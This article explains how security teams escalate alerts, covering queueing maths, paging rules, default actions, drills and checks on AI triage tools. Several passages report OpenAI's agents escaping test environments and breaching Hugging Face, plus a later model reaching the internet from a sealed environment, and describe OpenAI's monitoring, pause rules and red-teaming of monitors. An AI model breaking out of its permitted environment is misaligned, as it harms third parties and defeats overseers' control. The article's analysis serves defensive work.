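Of these examples, Capita makes the strongest case for automation. The alert was clear, the right action was easy to take and to reverse, and all that was missing was someone to take it. More analysts would also have solved the problem. Capita more than doubled the number it employed after the attack, which the ICO took as proof that the company could have afforded to do so earlier.

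An AI triage tool might have shown R.R. Donnelley's staff in the first week that the intruder was taking over the network, if it had connected the 23 alerts as Hugging Face's tool did with its signals. But a tool that judged each alert separately could have closed the same 20 alerts faster and left the company no better informed. Even a perfect summary would have gone to people who had no time to act on it.

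In June, OpenAI's responders had the alert and knew its source but made the wrong decision about what to do, so more staff or a quicker alert would not have made much difference. The British Library's staff made a similar mistake when they unblocked the suspicious account. A rule written beforehand to stop any test that reaches outside its permitted area until someone shows that it is safe would have led to a more cautious response than the people on duty chose. People would still have had to decide whether the repairs were good enough to start again, and OpenAI got that decision wrong on 7 July.

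At Capita, waiting for a person to act let a problem with one laptop grow into a huge theft. At R.R. Donnelley and OpenAI, people saw part of the evidence in time, and the harm came from what they didn't know or didn't ask. These cases therefore don't support a general claim that people are too slow and software should take over.

They also can't show how often correct alerts go to waste, because the public mostly hears about the failures. If an analyst isolates a laptop at 8.05am and nothing more happens, no regulator writes a penalty notice about it. Suppose organisations respond late to 5% of real alerts, and that a late response leads to a published breach 20% of the time and a prompt one 0.5% of the time. Out of 10,000 real alerts:

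- late responses that end in a published breach: 500 × 0.20 = 100
- prompt responses that end in a published breach: 9,500 × 0.005 = about 48

Two-thirds of the published breaches would then involve a late response, even though organisations responded promptly to 95% of the alerts. Hindsight adds to the distortion, because an investigator who knows how the attack ended can pick out the one alert that mattered, while the analyst saw it among hundreds of others.

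An organisation can get better evidence from its own response times, which include alerts that did not lead to a breach. Capita's monthly figures, for example, showed from November 2022 that about three-quarters of high-priority alerts were waiting longer than an hour. Senior managers had received a proposal to pay for improvements in September 2022, and they approved it in January 2023, two months before the intruder arrived.

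## How to get an alert to the right person in time

An escalation path sets who hears about an alert, how soon they must respond, and what happens if they don't. Capita needed one because its alert waited in a queue that nobody had time to read. OpenAI's June alert reached the right people quickly, but they weren't required to stop the test while they were unsure. A good path therefore has to cover how people decide what to do, as well as how quickly the alert reaches them.

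### From threshold to record

The first step is to set a severity threshold, which separates alerts that can wait in the queue from those that should interrupt somebody. The freight company might page someone when two independent sources point to an intruder, or when an alert involves an administrator account or the customer server. If the threshold is too high, a real attack waits among the routine alerts. Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the July intrusion, according to noze, but the company's systems failed to raise the alerts' severity. A threshold that is too low wakes people for false alarms, and they start ignoring their phones. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book about running large online services, recommends at most two incidents per 12-hour on-call shift, because each takes about six hours to deal with properly. A SOC can count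 how many pages each threshold would have produced last month and choose one that its staff could handle.

Each alert should go to one named person. If it goes to a group, each member can assume that someone else has picked it up. Names go out of date when people swap shifts or leave, so the paging software should read them from the rota used to calculate on-call pay, because staff have a good reason to keep that rota correct.

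The alert has to wake the right person. An email won't do that, so a phone call that repeats every minute and overrides silent mode is better. The paging service should also work without the company's own logins and email, because an intruder may have access to them and the company's containment measures may lock responders out of them.

The recipient then acknowledges the page, usually by pressing a key, and the calls stop. A half-awake person can do this and fall asleep again, so the software should resume calling if the recipient hasn't opened the evidence within, say, five minutes.

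If nobody acknowledges the page in five minutes, the software calls a backup. If each person answers 80% of pages within five minutes, adding a backup cuts the share left unanswered from 20% after five minutes to 4% after ten. This assumes that their failures are independent, which they won't be if both people use the same phone network or are at the same event.

If no one decides within the time limit, the software takes the default action and tells everyone it called that it has done so. This can go wrong if the software lacks permission on that machine, or if the action is harder to reverse than anyone thought. People may also assume that the action has ended the incident, as Capita's staff seem to have done after isolating the laptop.

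A person with the authority to decide should choose or refuse a specific action, and set a time to look again if they refuse. "Keep an eye on it" is not enough, because it leaves unclear who is watching and what would change their mind.

Finally, the software records when each step happened, what evidence the person had on screen, what they chose and why. If staff reconstruct this the next day, they will remember the evidence as clearer than it was. The record also helps lawyers work out when a reporting deadline started.

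### Why a one-hour target needs spare capacity

The earlier queueing formula gave the average wait when alerts arrive at random and one analyst takes 15 minutes over each, or clears four an hour. Adding the handling time gives the average time from an alert's arrival to its completion:

average time in hours = 1 ÷ (4 − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Average time to completion | Alerts that take over an hour |
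|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour | 37% |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 hours | 67% |

When 3.6 alerts arrive an hour and an analyst can clear four, two-thirds of the alerts will miss a one-hour target, though a manager may conclude from those rates that the SOC has enough staff. Even at three alerts an hour, where the average time is exactly one hour, more than a third will miss the target.

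To complete 95% of alerts within an hour, the analyst can take only one an hour, which leaves her with no alerts to work on for three-quarters of the shift. If she only has to start work on them within an hour, she can take about 1.8 an hour. She can fill the gaps with work that she can drop at once, such as writing detection rules or checking alerts that AI has closed.

At 3.6 alerts an hour, adding a second analyst to the same queue cuts the average time to completion from two and a half hours to 19 minutes.

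Sorting the queue also helps, and costs less. Suppose a tenth of the 3.6 alerts an hour are severe and the lone analyst always takes those first. A severe alert then waits about 15 minutes, compared with 135 minutes in an unsorted queue, while the others wait 148 minutes. If she is paged and drops her current work for each severe alert, it waits only a minute and a half on average. But a real attack that the software has labelled routine still waits almost two and a half hours, so the gain depends on the software rating severity correctly.

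These are optimistic figures. The formulas assume that alerts arrive independently, whereas a real intrusion can set off dozens at once.

### When to stop waiting for an answer

The default action should run when another minute of waiting is likely to cost more than an answer would save. The earlier cost rule used p for the probability that the intrusion is real and C for the cost of acting wrongly. Let r be the chance that somebody answers in the next minute, and d the damage a real intruder does in that minute. If the person always answers correctly, waiting is worthwhile as long as

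r × (1 − p) × C > p × d

The left side is the expected saving from an answer that prevents a wrong action, and the right side is the expected damage while waiting for that answer.

Suppose software is about to disable a depot manager's account. The chance of an intrusion is 30%, disabling the account by mistake would cost £2,000, and a real intruder would do £60 of damage a minute. The left side is r × £1,400 and the right side is £18, so the software should wait while r is above about 1.3%.

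Now suppose that in the company's drills, people answer 10% of the remaining unanswered pages in each of the first 15 minutes, but only 1% in each minute after that, because anyone who hasn't answered by then is asleep or has no signal. The time limit should be 15 minutes, by which point people will have answered nearly 80% of pages. If the intruder would do £600 of damage a minute instead, the software should disable the account immediately.

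The damage per minute is the hardest number to estimate, partly because damage jumps when the intruder reaches a second machine or finds the customer database, rather than rising steadily. So the company should also set a time limit based on breakout times, such as the 20 minutes after first login in the freight company's earlier plan. The limit has to run from the suspicious activity. If it runs from when the page goes out, an alert that has already spent an hour in the queue gets another 20 minutes.

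A default action must be easy to undo, because it will sometimes run when a person would have refused it. If the best response is hard to reverse, the software can take a milder step, such as blocking large transfers out of a server, and keep calling people about the rest. Managers can approve a more drastic default in advance, as in the factory example, but they should approve it for a specific situation, not for every unanswered call.

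### The rules OpenAI and Hugging Face adopted

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set two 30-minute limits, which its technical report describes. The first is a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of monitoring detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they "are expected to pause the relevant activity".

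The August rule relied on people to pause the work when problems went unresolved, so CyberScoop overstated it by reporting that the pause would be automatic. OpenAI was then still building software to end a test when nobody answers a page.

The rule requires responders to have good evidence before they let a hacking test continue, whereas in June they let one continue because they had no strong reason to stop it. Under the rule, tracing the June alert to the test wouldn't have been enough, because agents really were probing the network. But a responder could still call the alert a false positive because its source was known. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false positive as an alert about activity that either didn't happen or was within the test's permitted limits.

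OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that covers all reinforcement-learning runs and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the monitored models' computing use. Most companies wouldn't pay that much to monitor their ordinary systems, but they could justify it for a handful of critical servers.

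By November OpenAI had a faster way to stop work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a service called Control Room, which has to authorise a research job before a model can produce output for it. When a monitoring system determines that a job should stop, it signals Control Room, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every job. That suits research, which OpenAI can restart later, but a freight company that set up its security software the same way would lose its booking service whenever the software crashed.

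The 35 seconds covers only the last step. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its most advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. Activity that began just after a check could then continue for about 90 minutes even if every time limit was met: 30 until the next check, 30 until the notification and 30 for the decision. The fastest quarter of intruders in Palo Alto Networks' cases stole data within 72 minutes.

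OpenAI has responded faster than its limits require at least once. In September a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and the company's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests.

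Under Hugging Face's new rule, a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which deals with the weekend delay. But the rule sets no public time limit for a decision and no default action, so a responder who answers promptly could still take all night to decide. It also works only if the software rates a real attack as high severity.

### A message that fits on one screen

A person who has just woken up will probably read the alert on a phone. Instead of an hour of calls on the night of the breach, the freight company's operations director could have received this message:

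> **Decision needed by 10.31pm: cut off the customer server?**
>
> **Seen:** At 10.12pm an administrator account logged in to the customer server from an unfamiliar address abroad. It is opening customer files.
>
> **Inferred:** An intruder has the account's password, which was also saved on a laptop we isolated at 9.46pm.
>
> **Unknown:** Whether any files have left the company, and whether the intruder has other accounts.
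>
> **Choices:**
> - **A.** Block large transfers out of the server. Some customer reports will be late. Removing the block takes 1 minute.
> - **B.** Take the server offline. Online booking stops. Reconnecting and checking the server takes 20 minutes.
> - **C.** Disable the account. Overnight route planning stops. Re-enabling the account takes 1 minute, and planning must then be restarted by 3am.
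> - **D.** Leave everything running and look again at 10.45pm.
>
> **Risk of waiting:** The intruder could copy all 40,000 customer records in about 40 minutes.
>
> **Who may decide:** The operations director or deputy. The night analyst may choose A.
>
> **If nobody answers by 10.31pm:** Software does A and keeps calling.

The company can prepare most of the alert in advance, because the choices, their side effects, the steps to undo them and the names of the people authorised to decide are the same whoever the intruder is. During a breach, the analyst then has to write only what is seen, inferred and unknown, and estimate the harm that waiting could do.

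Separating what the logs contain from what someone has concluded lets the director question the conclusion. She may know, for example, that a contractor is working abroad this week. If a language model drafts the message, ordinary code should fill in the "Seen" line from the logs, with a link to the entries, because the model might present a guess as an observation. The line about unknowns guards against treating an empty search as good news. The message leaves out the AI's recommendation because people tend to accept one without checking, but the director could tap to see it.

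The best evidence for structured hand-offs comes from hospitals. In "Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program", Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied nine hospitals that taught junior doctors a fixed order for handing over patients. The doctors stated how ill the patient was, summarised the case, listed what needed doing, explained what might go wrong, and had the receiving doctor repeat the main points. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Hand-offs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

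The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, without random assignment, and the programme included training and feedback as well as the fixed order. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. Müller and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a simpler format, and found moderate evidence that it made patients safer, especially when staff used it over the telephone. Both formats were tested among clinicians who knew each other's work. An analyst explaining a server to an operations director has a harder job, so the benefit there could be larger or smaller.

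Repeating the decision back is still worth adopting because it takes ten seconds. If the director says "shut it down", the analyst can reply, "You want the server offline now and the account left on." But a well-formatted alert doesn't guarantee that people will act. R.R. Donnelley's provider sent a clear warning, but the staff who read it didn't investigate.

### Separate routes for technical, legal and executive decisions

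Lawyers need to hear about a possible breach early, but they rarely need to approve its containment. The same is true of most executives. If everyone joins one call, the technicians spend the call answering questions. The freight company could set up three routes that start at different points:

| Route | What starts it | Who gets the message | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | An alert crosses the severity threshold | Night analyst, then the incident lead | Isolate machines, disable accounts, block traffic |
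| Legal | Someone declares an incident, or personal data may be involved | Lawyer and data protection officer | Whom to notify, when, and what evidence to keep |
| Executive | A proposed action would stop a service, or a ransom demand arrives | Operations director for services, chief executive for ransoms | Shut down a service, pay or refuse |

The message to the lawyer should go out automatically at 9.45pm, when the night analyst declares an incident, so that nobody can forget to send it, as Twitter's staff did. It should say when a reporting deadline may have started and that containment is going ahead. The lawyer can then ask for logs to be kept, or start drafting a notice, while the technicians work.

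Lawyers should have the power to delay the destruction of evidence and the release of statements outside the company. Before wiping a server, for example, technicians should check that they have a copy the lawyer accepts. They should never wait for the lawyer's reply before isolating a laptop or blocking a transfer.

Lawyers who get a message about every escalation will stop reading them, so only declared incidents, not ordinary alerts, should trigger this route. One person should pass updates between the routes so that the chief executive doesn't have to ring the analyst for them.

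Responders also need written authority to stop work. OpenAI now gives paged responders the option to end an experiment. It also plans to clarify who may pause a test, isolate systems, take other containment steps, notify affected parties and restart tests. Restarting should need a higher level of authority than stopping, because a needless stop usually wastes some time, but restarting too early brings the danger back, as OpenAI found after its hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

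Toyota's factories have long used a similar arrangement. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which calls a team leader. If they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, the line stops. This gives the leader a short, fixed time to show that stopping isn't necessary, and the worker doesn't have to justify the stop.

Written authority won't help an analyst whose manager complains about every false alarm. The policy should promise that nobody will be punished for a stop made in good faith, and executives should thank the first person who makes a mistaken one. If a year passes without any stops, the security chief should ask the night staff whether they would feel able to make one.

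### Drills and planted alerts

A company needs to test its alert path at an inconvenient time to know whether it works. The freight company could run an unannounced drill by planting signs of an intruder on a spare laptop at 2am on a bank holiday. One person would control the drill and make sure nobody rang the police or shut down a real service. In some drills, the controller should tell the first recipient not to answer, so that the backup recipient and the default action are tested too. The drill should continue until someone has safely reconnected the laptop.

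Staff who expect drills may dismiss a real attack as another exercise, much as OpenAI's responders explained away the June alert. They should treat every alert as real until the controller confirms it is part of a drill, and the controller should check that all the activity belongs to the drill.

Smaller tests can run every week, using planted alerts with known answers to check whether the triage tool and the analysts catch an attack. Some of these alerts should come with a wrong AI verdict, because the override rate, which is how often people reject the tool's verdict, can't be interpreted without them. An override rate of 2% might mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. The low rate is reassuring if the same analysts reject 80% of the planted wrong verdicts, but if they reject only 5%, they are approving almost everything.

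The company should measure time to decision from the first suspicious activity until an action takes effect. It is better to report the median, the slowest tenth and the number of pages that ended in the default action than an average, which can leave out pages that nobody answered. If nine people answer a drill in about four minutes and a tenth never answers, the average among those who answered is still about four minutes.

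OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three kinds of test for its own monitoring: recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current activity, and red-teaming, in which people try to get past the monitors. When the company replayed the July incident, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, The Tribune reports. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself, and no independent check has been published. OpenAI also knew exactly what the agents had done when it improved the monitors, so the September detection is better evidence. Replaying old incidents is still an easy way to check whether a later change to the software has broken something.

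### Checking what the AI closed

To estimate how many alerts about real attacks the software wrongly closes on an ordinary day, which drills don't show, analysts have to re-examine a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the AI's reasons first. If they check 3,000 and find no missed attacks, they can be 95% confident that the share of wrong closures is below about 0.1%, by the same 3/n rule that applied to simulated isolations.

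At 10,000 closures a day, a rate of 0.1% allows about 10 missed attacks a day, and the hypothetical SOC receives only 10 real alerts a day. A tool that closed all of them would still have a 5% chance of passing the test.

At 15 minutes each, 3,000 checks take 750 hours, or about five months of one analyst's time. Reducing the upper limit to one miss a day would take 30,000 checks with no misses.

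OpenAI avoids the cost by using software for the next check. According to NDTV Profit, it sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first automatic screen to a second AI reviewer, while activity from its most advanced training runs goes straight to that reviewer. In a SOC with 10,000 closures a day, a 5% sample would be 500. If the tool missed 10 attacks a day, the sample would include one of them every two days on average. The second reviewer might miss it too, particularly if both models learned from the same data, so people should check some of its work.

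A SOC with little time should check more of the closed alerts where a mistake is likely or would do great harm. These include alerts the tool closed after searches that found nothing, alerts it labelled "undetermined", and anything involving an administrator account. The SOC then has to calculate a separate error rate for each group, because a sample weighted towards difficult cases will make the tool look worse than it is.

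Planted attacks complement the random sample because they measure the share of real attacks that the tool misses. If the tool catches all 60 in a varied set, its miss rate on similar attacks is probably below 5%. That result is much more useful than 3,000 clean closures and takes far less work. But people can only plant attacks they have thought of, so the random sample is more likely to reveal a kind of attack that nobody expected.

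### Organisations without night staff

Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and in practice five or six to cover holidays. A 40-person accountancy firm can't afford that, but it can still respond at night by letting software do more.

The time-limit formula supports this. If nobody is available to answer, r is zero and waiting is never worthwhile. A mistake also does less harm at night, because an accountant whose laptop is isolated at 2am won't notice until morning. The firm could let its security software isolate laptops and disable ordinary accounts immediately between 7pm and 7am, but require a person's approval during the day. Any system that people use at night, such as a server that processes payroll, needs its own rule.

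The firm can also reduce what an intruder can do while everyone is asleep. It could block remote logins overnight except for staff who ask in advance, keep administrator accounts disabled until someone needs them, and limit how many files one account can download in an hour. The download limit is especially useful against the thefts from online services that take only minutes.

Many small firms hire an outside company to watch their alerts. The contract should let the provider isolate machines and disable accounts without calling the firm, and should specify what the provider must pass on. The firm should test the service with a planted alert at night. It should also have access to the alerts the provider closed, and someone there should review a few each month.

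For the few alerts that need an employee, the firm can put two people on a rota and send only very reliable signals to their phones. Tripwires are a good source of such signals. They are decoys, such as a file named "passwords" or an account that no employee uses, so almost anyone who touches one is an intruder. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, but a small firm can set up a simple one in an afternoon.

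Whoever answers the alert may not be a security specialist, so they should keep a printed sheet at home with phone numbers for the provider, the insurer and the lawyer, and instructions for disconnecting the office from the internet without switching off the computers. This won't protect files held in an online service, so the sheet should also explain how to lock those accounts. The first person in the office next morning should ring the provider before reconnecting anything the software isolated overnight.
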